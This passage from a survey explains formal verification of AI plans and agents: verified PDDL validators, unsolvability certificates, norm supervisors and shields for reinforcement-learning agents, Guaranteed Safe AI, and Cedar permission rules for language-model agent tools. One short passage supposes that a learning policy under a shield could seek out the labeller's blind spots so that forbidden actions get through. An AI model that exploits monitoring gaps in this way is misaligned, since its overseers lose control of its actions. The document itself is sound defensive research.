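Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, settled ambiguities in a large part of PDDL by writing the definitions in Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant that Benzmüller and colleagues used for deontic logics. In their definitions, an action's deletions are applied before its additions, so a fact that the action both deletes and adds is true afterwards. They left out one feature, declaring a type as a subtype of "either A or B", because existing validators seem to interpret it differently.

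Their definition of a valid plan follows the table above. An empty plan leads from state *M* to state *M*′ exactly when the two are the same. A plan that starts with action α leads from *M* to *M*′ exactly when *M* satisfies the precondition of α and the rest of the plan leads to *M*′ from the state that α produces. A plan is valid if its actions have arguments of the right types and it leads from the initial state to a state that satisfies the goal. Preconditions may contain "not", "or" and "if … then", so before evaluating them the definition extends the state with the negation of every fact not in it.

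The main theorem concerns a program called check_plan, which takes a problem *P* and a sequence of actions π:

check_plan *P* π = Inr ⟷ wf_problem *P* ∧ valid_plan *P* π

The program returns Inr when it accepts a plan. The right side states that the problem is well-formed, for example that no two actions share a name, and that the plan is valid. Because the theorem is an equivalence, the program accepts every valid plan for a well-formed problem and never accepts an invalid plan.

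The theorem does not establish that valid_plan is the right definition, so a person has to read the definition. It takes 50 lines in Isabelle, compared with 224 in VAL and 163 in INVAL. VAL is the validator that most planning competitions use. INVAL is slower, and its author wanted it to resemble the written semantics closely. Abdulaziz and Lammich call these counts only indicative, because the three programs support different features.

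They also proved several theorems as sanity checks. One shows that executing a well-typed plan never produces a malformed state, such as one with a city inside a truck, where only packages can be. Another relates their definition to an older account of actions by the logician Vladimir Lifschitz, to which they added conditions. One condition requires every added fact to be true after the action, so the proof would have failed if the main definition had added facts before deleting any. The two definitions therefore agree, but the same people wrote both and could have made the same mistake twice.

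### From definitions to a fast program

A computer cannot run the definition directly because it refers to abstract sets and to the existence of a suitable final state. Abdulaziz and Lammich turned the definition into a program in two stages and proved that each stage preserves the meaning.

They first replaced the abstract definitions with algorithms. For instance, a truck counts as a physical object if a chain of subtype declarations connects the two types, and the program searches for such a chain depth-first. They then replaced mathematical sets with efficient data structures such as balanced search trees, a step that an Isabelle library largely automates. Finally, Isabelle's code generator produced a Standard ML program.

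Neither the command-line interface nor the parser that reads the PDDL files has a correctness proof. If the parser dropped a "not" from a precondition, check_plan would give a correct answer about the wrong problem. Users also have to trust the ML compiler and, for the theorem itself, Isabelle's kernel. Even so, the fourth of the five conditions, that the program derives only by the rules, is better supported here than for Jensen's GOAL agents, because Isabelle generated the code from the definitions in the proof.

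The verified validator is also fast. In a domain called Visitall, VAL, INVAL and the verified validator each accepted 70 plans. The slowest check took 0.53 seconds with VAL, 1.30 seconds with the verified validator and 51 seconds with INVAL. For 406 logistics plans, the verified validator's slowest check took 0.024 seconds, half as long as VAL's. Verification often slows software down much more than this. Abdulaziz and Lammich mention a verified model checker that is about 400 times slower than its best-known unverified counterpart.

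### Faults in VAL

VAL crashed on 111 of the nearly 1,400 competition plans in the comparison. On problems they constructed themselves, Abdulaziz and Lammich also found a fault that made VAL accept incorrect plans. This is more dangerous than a crash, which leaves the plan uncertified.

VAL could confuse two different facts whose object names spell the same string when joined. For example, if an action required P(OA, OB) and the current state contained only P(O, AOB), VAL treated the requirement as satisfied because both pairs of names spell OAOB. It also sometimes rejected a valid plan that contained an action without preconditions. INVAL ran forever if the type declarations formed a cycle and its type checker was on.

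Researchers had used VAL on the competition problems for years without any of these faults showing up. The problems were a large test set, but people tend to give objects names like "truck1" and "city2", which rarely produce a collision. Abdulaziz and Lammich reported the faults to the developers, so later versions of VAL may not have them. *AI Planning Languages Semantics* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2020) publishes the definitions and verified checkers.

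### Actions that take time

In *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, Abdulaziz and Koller (2022) verified a validator for plans whose actions have durations and may overlap. Each action has preconditions and effects at both its start and its end, and an invariant that must hold in between. In their example, two lifts carry passengers between two floors, and a lift's door must stay closed while the lift moves, so a plan that opened the door one minute into a three-minute ride would be invalid.

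When events are simultaneous, one action might add a fact at the same moment another deletes it. The definition prevents this by allowing two events to coincide only if neither adds a fact that the other deletes and neither changes a fact that the other's preconditions mention. Within a single event, deletions still happen before additions.

Fox and Long had defined validity for such plans by a procedure that checks each invariant halfway between consecutive events. Abdulaziz and Koller thought this was too much like describing an algorithm. They wrote a more abstract definition, proved it equivalent to the original, and verified an executable validator against it. A readable definition matters because it is the part that users have to judge for themselves.

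### Planning with a SAT solver

Abdulaziz and Kurz (2020), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, also verified part of a planner. SAT-based planning turns the question "is there a plan with at most *h* steps?" into a formula of propositional logic. The formula has a letter for each fact and each action at each step, and it requires that the initial state and goal hold and that every action respects its preconditions and effects. A program called a SAT solver then searches for an assignment of true and false to the letters that satisfies the formula. If it finds one, a decoder reads the plan from the action letters. In the delivery example, the formula for two steps is unsatisfiable, while the formula for three steps yields the plan in the table.

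Two theorems cover the translation:

- If the decoder turns an assignment into a plan, the plan is valid.
- If a valid plan with at most *h* steps exists and the encoder produces a formula for *h*, then some assignment satisfies the formula.

A plan validator could replace the first theorem, since it would catch any invalid plan, but not the second. If an encoder adds a constraint that is too strict, the solver will wrongly report that there is no plan, which leaves the validator with nothing to check. Abdulaziz and Kurz found this error in practice when they compared their encoder with Madagascar, a leading SAT-based planner, which sometimes reported that no plan of a certain length existed when one did. Their encoder is about ten times slower and does not handle actions whose effects depend on conditions.

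A correct answer for one value of *h* does not settle whether a longer plan exists. A shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so with *n* facts it has at most 2ⁿ − 1 steps. The delivery problem has five facts, so its bound is 31 steps, but with 100 facts the bound exceeds 10³⁰. Tighter bounds exist for many problems, and one can also prove directly that no plan of any length exists.

### Proving that no plan exists

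An operator may need to know that no sequence of permitted actions can open a valve while someone is inside a tank. If none can, the planner should report that the problem is unsolvable, and the operator needs a reason to believe that report. The organizers of a 2016 competition for unsolvable problems could only deter guessing, which they did by disqualifying a planner from a whole domain if it falsely reported a problem as unsolvable.

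Eriksson and colleagues proposed that the planner supply a set *S* of states as a certificate. The certificate is correct if three things are true:

1. *S* contains the initial state.
2. *S* contains no goal state.
3. Every action applicable in a state in *S* leads to a state in *S*.

They call a set with the third property *inductive*, meaning that no action can take the system out of it. The system starts in *S* by the first property, so it stays there and, by the second, never reaches a goal. Conversely, if a problem has no plan, the set of all states reachable from the initial state has all three properties. A certificate therefore exists exactly when the problem is unsolvable.

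Suppose the crane in Paris is broken, so the truck can no longer load there. It can still drive in both directions, load in London and unload anywhere. Let *S* be the set of states in which the package is neither in the truck nor in London. The initial state is in *S*, and no goal state is. Driving changes only the truck's position, so it leads from any state in *S* to another state in *S*. Loading in London requires the package to be there, and unloading requires it to be in the truck, so neither action is applicable in *S*. Every reachable state is therefore in *S*, so no plan can deliver the package.

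The description of *S* doesn't include the truck's location. With 20 trucks that can each be in either city, more than a million states are reachable, but the certificate is still one short sentence. *S* also includes impossible states, such as one with the truck in both cities, but this is harmless because none of them is a goal state.

In practice the certificate is a formula that describes the set. Eriksson and colleagues showed that if the formula has a suitable form, such as a binary decision diagram (a graph that represents a formula by successive yes-or-no choices), a program can check it in time polynomial in the size of the formula and the problem. But the formula may be huge. Abdulaziz and Kurz point out that short certificates cannot exist for every problem unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. The same limit applies to plans,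 since some problems have only extremely long ones.

Eriksson and colleagues modified the Fast Downward planner to produce certificates and tested it with two search heuristics on 702 unsolvable problems. The planner had 30 minutes for each problem, and the checker had four hours.

| Problems | First heuristic (h^max) | Second heuristic (merge-and-shrink) |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner reports no plan | 212 | 223 |
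| Modified planner also produces a certificate | 136 | 191 |
| Checker confirms the certificate | 123 | 155 |

So 58% of the original planner's negative answers had a confirmed certificate with the first heuristic, and 70% did with the second. These rates are respectable for a first attempt, but someone who needs a certified answer will often not get one.

The 2017 checker was a C++ program that had not been proved correct. *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning* later presented a validator, written and verified in the proof assistant Lean 4, for a newer certificate system by Eriksson. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) addresses unsolvability certification for problems whose actions have durations.

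### Plans from language models

The theorem about check_plan makes no assumption about the source of the plan. If the checker accepts a plan, the plan is valid for the given problem, even if it came from a buggy planner, a random number generator or a language model.

This makes planning an unusually safe use of language models, which have recently become good at it. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new problems from eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The models received the PDDL files and could not use tools. For a second test, they replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to an ordinary planner. The researchers discarded every plan that VAL rejected.

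| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Some of these plans are too long for a person to check, including one by GPT-5 with 1,729 steps. Gemini's reasoning traces showed that it often recognized four of the eight domains despite the random names, so memory of similar problems may have helped it there. In the other four, it solved only seven fewer problems than it had before the names were randomized, which is good evidence that it was not just recalling solutions. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had language models write Python programs that solve every problem in a domain, with a guarantee that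 the resulting plans are valid relative to the domain file. They found that meaningless symbols sometimes even improved results.

The validator makes a language model's accepted plans reliable but does not help when the model finds none. Gemini failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and neither its failure nor its claim that no plan exists proves that a problem is unsolvable. A language model could in principle propose an inductive set as well, because the certificate checker, like the validator, works the same way whatever the source. The language models also needed clusters of graphics processors and orders of magnitude more energy than the ordinary planners, which ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds. But language models and ordinary planners have different strengths. Gemini solved 44 of 45 problems in a domain about making sandwiches, where the best planner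 solved 31, but only 16 in a domain about planetary rovers, where the best planner solved 34. An operator can run both and keep any plan that passes the validator.

Faults were found in VAL in 2018, so Corrêa and colleagues are too generous in calling it sound, though their problems are unlikely to contain names that trigger the known fault. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses a custom checker that parses each action, tests its preconditions and then tests the goal in the final state. A verified validator could do the same job for classical plans with little extra effort.

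### Domains written by language models

Most users don't write PDDL. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) describes a second line of research, in which a language model translates the user's description into PDDL and an ordinary planner finds the plan. The planner and the validator are then sound only relative to the PDDL files that the language model wrote. *SPAR* (2025), which generates domain files for drones, points out that the quality of the domain file limits everything computed from it.

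According to *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), running a planner reliably exposes errors in these files that make a problem invalid or unsolvable, which can include a missing object, an inconsistently used predicate or an incomplete initial state. The language model can then use the error message to correct the file.

An error that makes the problem *easier* produces no error message. Suppose that the language model forgets that the truck must be in the same city as the package in order to load it. The truck is in London and the package is in Paris. The planner now finds a plan with two steps:

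1. Load the package in Paris. The only remaining precondition, that the package is in Paris, is true.
2. Unload it in London. The truck is in London and the package is in the truck, so this is also applicable.

The plan is valid, and check_plan accepts it, as the theorem requires. In the real world, the package is still in Paris. The third of the five conditions has failed because the domain file contains a false premise about loading.

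Certificates of unsolvability have the opposite weakness. If the crane works but the language model omits the action of loading in Paris, the problem has the same certificate as before. The checker will confirm that no plan exists, and the operator may give up on a delivery that was possible.

Researchers usually look for such errors by comparing the generated domain with a correct one. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025), VAL checks the syntax and Fast Downward searches for a plan, but human experts then compare the actions, predicates and types with a reference solution, partly because the language model often chooses different names. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) automates the comparison. With feedback and a search through alternative versions, gpt-5-mini produced a correct domain at least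 once for every domain in the test. This result is encouraging, but it is weaker for users than for researchers, who can identify the correct version using the reference domain. A user who already had a reference domain would not need the language model.

Without a reference, an engineer can still test the domain file with plans that ought to fail. For example, if the validator accepts a plan that loads a package in Paris onto a truck in London, the file is missing a precondition. Such tests find only the mistakes that someone thought to look for. No plan validator can determine whether the file faithfully formalizes what the user meant.

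## A learned game player supervised by formal norms

A plan validator can check a whole plan before anyone carries it out, but a program trained by reinforcement learning usually has no plan to check, because it chooses one action at a time. During training it tries actions, receives rewards and penalties, and learns a *policy*, a function that picks an action in each state. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021) use a deontic reasoner to supervise such a policy. At every step, the reasoner removes the actions that break a norm, and the policy chooses among the rest.

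Their test case is the arcade game Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze with 97 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts that wander at random. It gains 10 points for each food pellet and loses 1 point per time step. If it eats all the food, it wins the game and gains 500 points. If it collides with a ghost, it loses the game and 500 points, but after it eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" and it can eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" norm forbids eating either ghost, and the "vegetarian" norm forbids eating only the blue one. The vegan norm lowers the highest possible score from 2,170 to 1,370.

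### One move, step by step

The supervisor reasons in defeasible deontic logic, whose rules allow exceptions. An obligation follows if an applicable rule supports it and every rule for the opposite either does not apply or is overridden by a stronger rule. When two orders conflict, defeasible logic derives neither obligation unless one order outranks the other, whereas standard deontic logic would make everything obligatory.

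Suppose Pac-Man is at (2, 3) in an open part of the maze, with a scared ghost directly north at (2, 4) and the other ghost far away.

1. A translator turns the game state into facts: Pac-Man is at (2, 3), the ghost is at (2, 4), and the ghost is scared.
2. It also generates rules for when a ghost is in range of an action. Because the ghost may move too, it is in range if it is at most one cell from where the action would put Pac-Man. The ghost is therefore in range of North and of Stop. East, South and West all lead to cells two steps away from it.
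3. The norm base contains the rule that Pac-Man ought not to eat the ghost.
4. For each action, another rule forbids the action if eating the ghost is forbidden, the ghost is scared and it is in range. The theorem prover SPINdle derives that North and Stop are forbidden.
5. The supervisor passes East, South and West to the policy, which picks the one with the highest estimated future reward.

Neufeld and colleagues sketch a proof that this procedure returns either only compliant actions or no actions. "Compliant" here means compliant with the norms as someone encoded them. Defeasible rules are not sound in the strict sense, because applying "birds usually fly" to the true premise that Tweety is a bird gives a false conclusion if Tweety is a penguin. This matters less for norms, since laws and instructions often have exceptions. But the first of the five conditions then requires only that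 the prover apply the norms and their priorities as written.

### When every move breaks a norm

Now suppose that Pac-Man is in a narrow corridor with a scared ghost on each side. Going north or south may mean eating one ghost, and if Pac-Man stops, either ghost may walk into it. No action complies, so the supervisor looks for the least bad one. It adds the assumption that a given action is obligatory, runs SPINdle again, and computes

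score = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated.

It does this for every possible action and keeps those with the highest score. If the norm base has separate rules for the two ghosts, stopping defeats two prohibitions and each of the other moves defeats one, so North and South tie and the policy chooses between them.

The score counts every norm equally, which is harmless in Pac-Man but not elsewhere. For example, a hospital robot using it would injure a patient if the only alternative was to break two rules about noise. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilt the supervisor around DLV, a solver for logic programs. A weak constraint is a rule that a solution may break for a stated penalty, so a designer can penalize injuries more than noise, but someone still has to choose the penalties.

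### Scores and violations

Neufeld and colleagues trained two policies. The "safe" one learned to avoid all ghosts, because its training did not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones. The "hungry" one learned to hunt scared ghosts. Each row of the table covers 100 games.

| Policy and norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
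| Safe, no supervisor | 88% | 1,189.4 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Hungry, no supervisor | 87% | 1,503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Safe, vegan | 89% | 1,193.4 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Hungry, vegan | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hungry, vegetarian | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Hungry, vegetarian, with danger zones | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The supervisor stopped the hungry policy from eating 170 ghosts in 100 games. The lost ghosts were worth 340 points per game, and five more wins per 100 games added back about 50. These two changes account for the 292-point drop in the average score, so the supervisor did not make Pac-Man play worse in other respects.

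The zeros in the fourth row do not rule out violations. Under the same norms, the safe policy ate three ghosts, and according to the paper, "somewhat regular violations" are to be expected in the vegan game because ghosts can trap Pac-Man in a corridor. Having no violations in 100 games is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a violation in up to 3% of games.

The supervisor also keeps a log of violations, which revealed a mistake in the norm base. The norm base wrongly assumed that Pac-Man can eat only a ghost that is already scared. If a ghost is next to a power pellet, Pac-Man can eat both in a single move, and no rule forbids the move because the ghost is not yet scared when the move is chosen. Neufeld and colleagues responded by forbidding Pac-Man to enter four places in the maze where a violation might become unavoidable. The blue ghost then survived all 100 games, compared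 with one death before. But even if the true death rate were still 1%, there would be a 37% chance of no deaths in 100 games. The reason to trust the repair is therefore the analysis of the maze, which would have to be redone for a different maze.

### Training the norms into the policy

A supervisor that looks only one move ahead cannot keep Pac-Man out of a corridor where it will later have no compliant move. A policy can learn to avoid such corridors if it is penalized for violations during training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) used the supervisor during both training and play, in a smaller game with one ghost. Its norm base included a duty of benevolence and a rule that eating a person is not benevolent.

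Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, wrote the norms in a temporal logic for finite runs and penalized the agent for violations, whereas the original restraining bolt rewarded it for compliance. The difference matters for duties that arise from a violation, such as a duty to erase unlawfully processed data. An agent rewarded for erasing such data could gain points by processing data unlawfully and then erasing it. With penalties, it would only lose points by doing so. In their case studies, the method handled such duties, exceptions and deadlines.

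Training with penalties for violations gives a weaker guarantee than running the supervisor. With the supervisor running, the chosen action complies with the encoded norms whenever any available action does, however badly the policy was trained. Training alone gives at best the policy with the highest expected total. If that total is game points minus penalties, an agent penalized 150 points for eating a ghost worth 200 still gains 50. Even with a penalty of 10,000, the best policy takes a 1% risk of a violation when doing so gains more than 100 points. Training may also fail to find the best policy. And when a norm changes, the designers have to train the policy again, whereas the 2021 supervisor needs only a new rule. It makes sense to use both, so that training keeps the agent out of traps and the supervisor blocks the violations that remain avoidable.

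### Shields

A *shield* is a filter that looks as many moves ahead as necessary. Its designers write the rule in temporal logic, for example □¬*b*, where *b* means "Pac-Man eats the blue ghost". They also need an abstract model of the environment, which lists the states that each action might lead to. A program then computes the shield from the rule and the model.

1. Mark every state in which the rule is already broken as lost.
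2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a lost state.
3. Repeat the second step until it marks no new states.
4. In each remaining state, permit only the actions that cannot lead to a lost state.

Every unmarked state has at least one permitted action, since otherwise the second step would have marked it. A permitted action leads only to unmarked states. So if the agent starts in an unmarked state and takes only permitted actions, it never breaks the rule. The argument resembles the one for certificates of unsolvability, where no action leads out of the certified set. Here some actions lead out of the set of unmarked states, and the shield blocks them.

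A shield would handle both of the supervisor's difficulties. As long as no ghost is scared, Pac-Man can always stop and leave the power pellets alone, so the ghosts cannot force a violation from these states. The shield would let Pac-Man eat a power pellet only where the ghosts could not force a violation before they recovered. The shield would not need to predict the ghosts' random walks, because the abstract model includes every move they could make.

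The guarantee holds only if the abstract model covers every transition that the real environment can make and the *labelling function*, which turns raw states or sensor data into the propositions used in the rules, is correct. These requirements are versions of the second and third of the five conditions. If the model also includes transitions that the environment cannot make, the shield blocks harmless actions, and in the extreme case it marks every state as lost.

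The designers know the rules of Pac-Man, but for a street or a hospital they would have to write the model from expert knowledge or learn it from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning a predictive model together with a symbolic abstraction that a verifier can analyse, and cites earlier research in which the abstraction's error could be measured. Measuring the error is useful, but a shield also needs the model to include rare transitions, and the average error can be low even when one is missing. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, likewise warns that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety.

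### A labeller that is right 99% of the time

Neufeld and colleagues' translator reads the positions of the ghosts from the game's own data, so its labels are exact. A robot has to recognize a person in a camera image, and engineers usually train a neural network to do it. Suppose this labeller has a 1% chance of missing a person at each step, independently of the other steps. Over 500 steps with a person in view, the chance of at least one miss is

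1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993,

or about 99.3%. A shield with a perfect proof would almost certainly work from a false premise at least once.

A miss does not always cause a violation. If the shield needs to block the policy's preferred action in 25 of the 500 steps, the chance of a miss in at least one of those is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%, which is still far too high for a machine that works near people. To keep the chance of any miss in 500 steps to 1%, the labeller could miss only about once in 50,000 steps. To demonstrate this rate with 95% confidence, an engineer would need to test about 150,000 independent images without a miss.

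The independence assumption is doubtful, however. Consecutive camera images look alike, so whatever hides a person in one image, such as glare or an unusual coat, will probably hide them in the next. The table compares three patterns of missed steps, each averaging five per run.

| How long a miss lasts | Chance of at least one miss in 500 steps |
|---|---|
| one step, independent of the others | 99.3% |
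| a block of 50 steps | 9.6% |
| the whole run | 1% |

The lower figures are not necessarily better. A robot that misses a person for a single step may recover at the next one, but a robot that misses them for 50 steps may drive into them. Correlation also weakens the common remedy of assuming that a person is present if any of the last three images shows one. This reduces the miss rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million if misses are independent, but it hardly helps if the same glare spoils all three images.

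Engineers measure the miss rate on images that resemble the training data, and the rate may be much higher in fog or in a hospital with different uniforms. If a change of surroundings raises the labeller's miss rate from 1 in 50,000 steps to 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one miss in 500 steps rises from 1% to 39%. The policy can also cause such a change itself. If it keeps learning while the shield is active, it earns more reward wherever a missed label lets a forbidden action through, so it may learn to seek out the situations that the labeller handles worst.

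### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes using three components to obtain guarantees of this kind for much more capable systems. A *world model* describes how the AI system's actions affect its environment, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* establishes that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. A shield fits this pattern, with its abstract model as the world model, its temporal-logic rule as the safety specification, and the computation of lost states as the verifier.

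The world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification, but it does not have to be complete. Where feasible, it should overapproximate these effects, allowing for more than can really happen. The guarantee must be quantitative, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm, but it need not rule out all risk.

Andrew Dickson (2024) replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which also addresses a related proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. He argues that proofs are about systems of symbols, so they can at most guarantee something about a rough approximation of the world over short periods. His example is the Mars rover Perseverance. Its engineers formally verified that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes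 roughly 20% of the risk to software. By these figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

Dickson also thinks the most serious threats are too complex to model. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation is also missing. Researchers at Google needed years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the map takes up 1.4 petabytes.

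A commenter on the post objects that the proposals did not ask for this. They include narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot produce certain pathogens or a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. A synthesizer that compares each order with a list of forbidden sequences doesn't need a model of the human body. The commenter is right, but the narrower goal gives a weaker guarantee. The theorem would show only that the machine never produces a sequence on the list, so it would not rule out a new pathogen that isn't listed.

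Dickson's demand for a precise simulation is too strong. The Pac-Man shield works without predicting where the ghosts will go, because it accounts for every move they could make. Physicists can similarly use conservation of energy to prove that a frictionless spring never moves beyond a certain distance, without computing its path. Such proofs need an overapproximation that includes the system's actual behaviour but is narrow enough to leave some useful actions permitted. This seems achievable for a power grid. Nobody has shown how to do it for the effects of a new virus, or of a chatbot's answer on everyone who might read it, so Dickson's scepticism is justified in those cases. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* is equally sceptical about biology. It supports using AI to write verified software but argues that this cannot replace work on AI safety.

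He grants that AI will help to find proofs but expects it to help much less with models and specifications, at least until it is superhuman, which would be too late. He also asks how a buyer could know that the machine they receive is the one that the proof describes. The user of a chatbot on a distant server has no way to check. A better world model would not solve this problem, because it concerns the fourth condition, that the running program derives conclusions only by the rules.

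### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Dalrymple began to put the idea into practice at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, through a £59 million programme. The original 2024 plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would propose actions in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials and prove them safe before anyone carried them out. ARIA hoped that a successful demonstration would help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers.

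The programme has since given up much of that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why he had cancelled an £18 million grant for machine-learning research. General-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills without the programme's help. ARIA later also dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can use the same capabilities without it, and according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had refuted the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

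Ammann (2026), the programme's new director, adds in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £18 million now funds open-source tools that AI agents can use to write formal models and proofs, and the first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA is supporting eight such projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

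This change of direction supports Dickson's view of what is feasible soon. Software is the area where he, too, expected verification to work, because a program's text is already a formal object. Ammann's plan also takes up several of Dickson's concerns. Ammann acknowledges that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit. Ammann also calls for ways to show that a proof belongs to the system in question. The plan includes monitors that compare incoming observations with the mathematical model while the system is running, which could reveal that the surroundings have changed before the shield's premises become badly wrong.

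The plan still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later goals, so ARIA has only postponed guarantees about the physical world. For now, its call for cybersecurity proposals requires teams to state their assumptions and the attacks they consider, and a separate team will try to break each verified component. If an attack succeeds even though the proof is correct, then an assumption was false, nobody had considered the attack, or the specification has a gap.

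## Access rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are functions that ordinary software runs at the model's request, such as sending an email or issuing a refund. A program can check each call before running it, much as the normative supervisor checked each of Pac-Man's moves. Getting the input for this check is easier than in a system that relies on a camera, because a tool call is already data and no neural network has to recognize a person in an image first.

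Cedar is a language that AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, developed for writing rules about what an application's users may do. According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023), the developers prove theorems about a formal description of the engine that applies these rules, then test whether the real program matches the description.

### A refund policy

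*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) defines the language. A request has four parts: a principal (the requester), an action, a resource (the target of the action) and a context (other data, such as a refund amount). Principals, actions and resources are entities, which can have attributes and belong to groups.

Here is a small policy set for an agent that handles refunds.

```
// Policy 1
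permit (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource
)
when { context.amount <= 100 && context.amount <= resource.total };

// Policy 2
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource
)
when { resource.disputed };
```

Policy 1 lets the support agent refund up to $100, but never more than the order cost. Policy 2 forbids refunding an order while the customer is disputing the payment with their bank, since the customer might otherwise get the money back twice.

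A request satisfies a policy if it matches the part in parentheses and makes the condition true. Cedar allows a request that satisfies at least one permit policy and no forbid policy, and denies every other request. Suppose the agent tries to refund $60 on each of two orders.

| | Order 1001 | Order 1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $80 | $90 |
| Disputed | no | yes |
| Satisfies Policy 1 (permit) | yes | yes |
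| Satisfies Policy 2 (forbid) | no | yes |
| Decision | Allow | Deny |

A refund of $150 would fail on either order because it satisfies no permit policy. A forbid policy always overrides a permit policy, so a conflict between them cannot make everything permissible, whereas conflicting duties in standard deontic logic make everything obligatory.

### When a policy raises an error

Suppose the customer is also disputing order 1003, but its record comes from an older database and has no "disputed" attribute. Policy 2 reads that attribute, so it raises an error. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that Cedar ignores any policy that raises an error. Cedar therefore allows the refund if it satisfies Policy 1.

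Ignoring a faulty permit policy is safe because it can only turn an Allow into a Deny, but ignoring a faulty forbid policy can turn a Deny into an Allow. Cedar reports which policies raised errors, so an application can guard against this by refusing the request whenever a forbid policy is faulty.

Cedar's validator can catch the problem earlier. It checks policies against a schema, which lists the types of entities, their attributes and the requests that each action accepts. If the schema declares "disputed" as an optional attribute, the validator rejects Policy 2 until its author tests whether the attribute exists. Two new conditions would pass:

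- `when { resource has disputed && resource.disputed }`
- `unless { resource has disputed && !resource.disputed }`

With the first condition, the forbid does not apply to order 1003, so Cedar still allows the refund but no longer reports an error. With the second, the forbid applies unless the record shows no dispute, so Cedar denies the refund. The validator accepts both conditions because neither can raise a type error. If the schema instead declares the attribute as required, Policy 2 passes validation unchanged, but the record of order 1003 violates the schema, so the validator's guarantee does not cover it.

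The validator does not rule out every error. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) lists arithmetic overflow among those that can occur at runtime. Suppose a designer permits all refunds and sets the limit with a forbid on `context.amount + context.fee > 100`. Cedar's integers have 64 bits, so an amount of 2⁶³ − 1 dollars (about nine quintillion) and a fee of 1 dollar cause an overflow. Cedar then ignores the forbid and allows the refund. The payment system would presumably reject a refund that large, but putting the limit in the permit, as Policy 1 does, is safer.

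### What the Lean proofs establish

Cedar's developers wrote a short reference version of the engine in the proof assistant Lean. Disselkoen and colleagues report proofs of the following properties:

- If a request satisfies any forbid policy, the engine denies it.
- If a request satisfies no permit policy, the engine denies it. (They list the equivalent statement, that every allowed request satisfies some permit, as a separate property.)
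- The order of the policies and any duplicates make no difference to the decision.
- To save time, the engine evaluates only policies that could be relevant to the request. The decision is the same as if it had evaluated all of them.
- If the validator accepts a policy, evaluating that policy never causes a type error.
- Every function terminates.

In Cutler and colleagues' version, the property about the validator requires the request and the data to conform to the schema, and every entity that the policy or the request mentions to exist in the data.

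The first two properties nearly restate the decision rule, which takes only a few lines of Lean. The validator was much harder to verify, and its proofs take 4,686 lines, compared with 347 for the evaluator and authorizer together. These proofs matter for safety because a forbid rule has no effect if it raises an error.

These theorems hold for every set of policies, even one whose only policy permits everything, so a developer needs a different tool to check whether particular policies do what their author wants.

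### Comparing two policy sets with a solver

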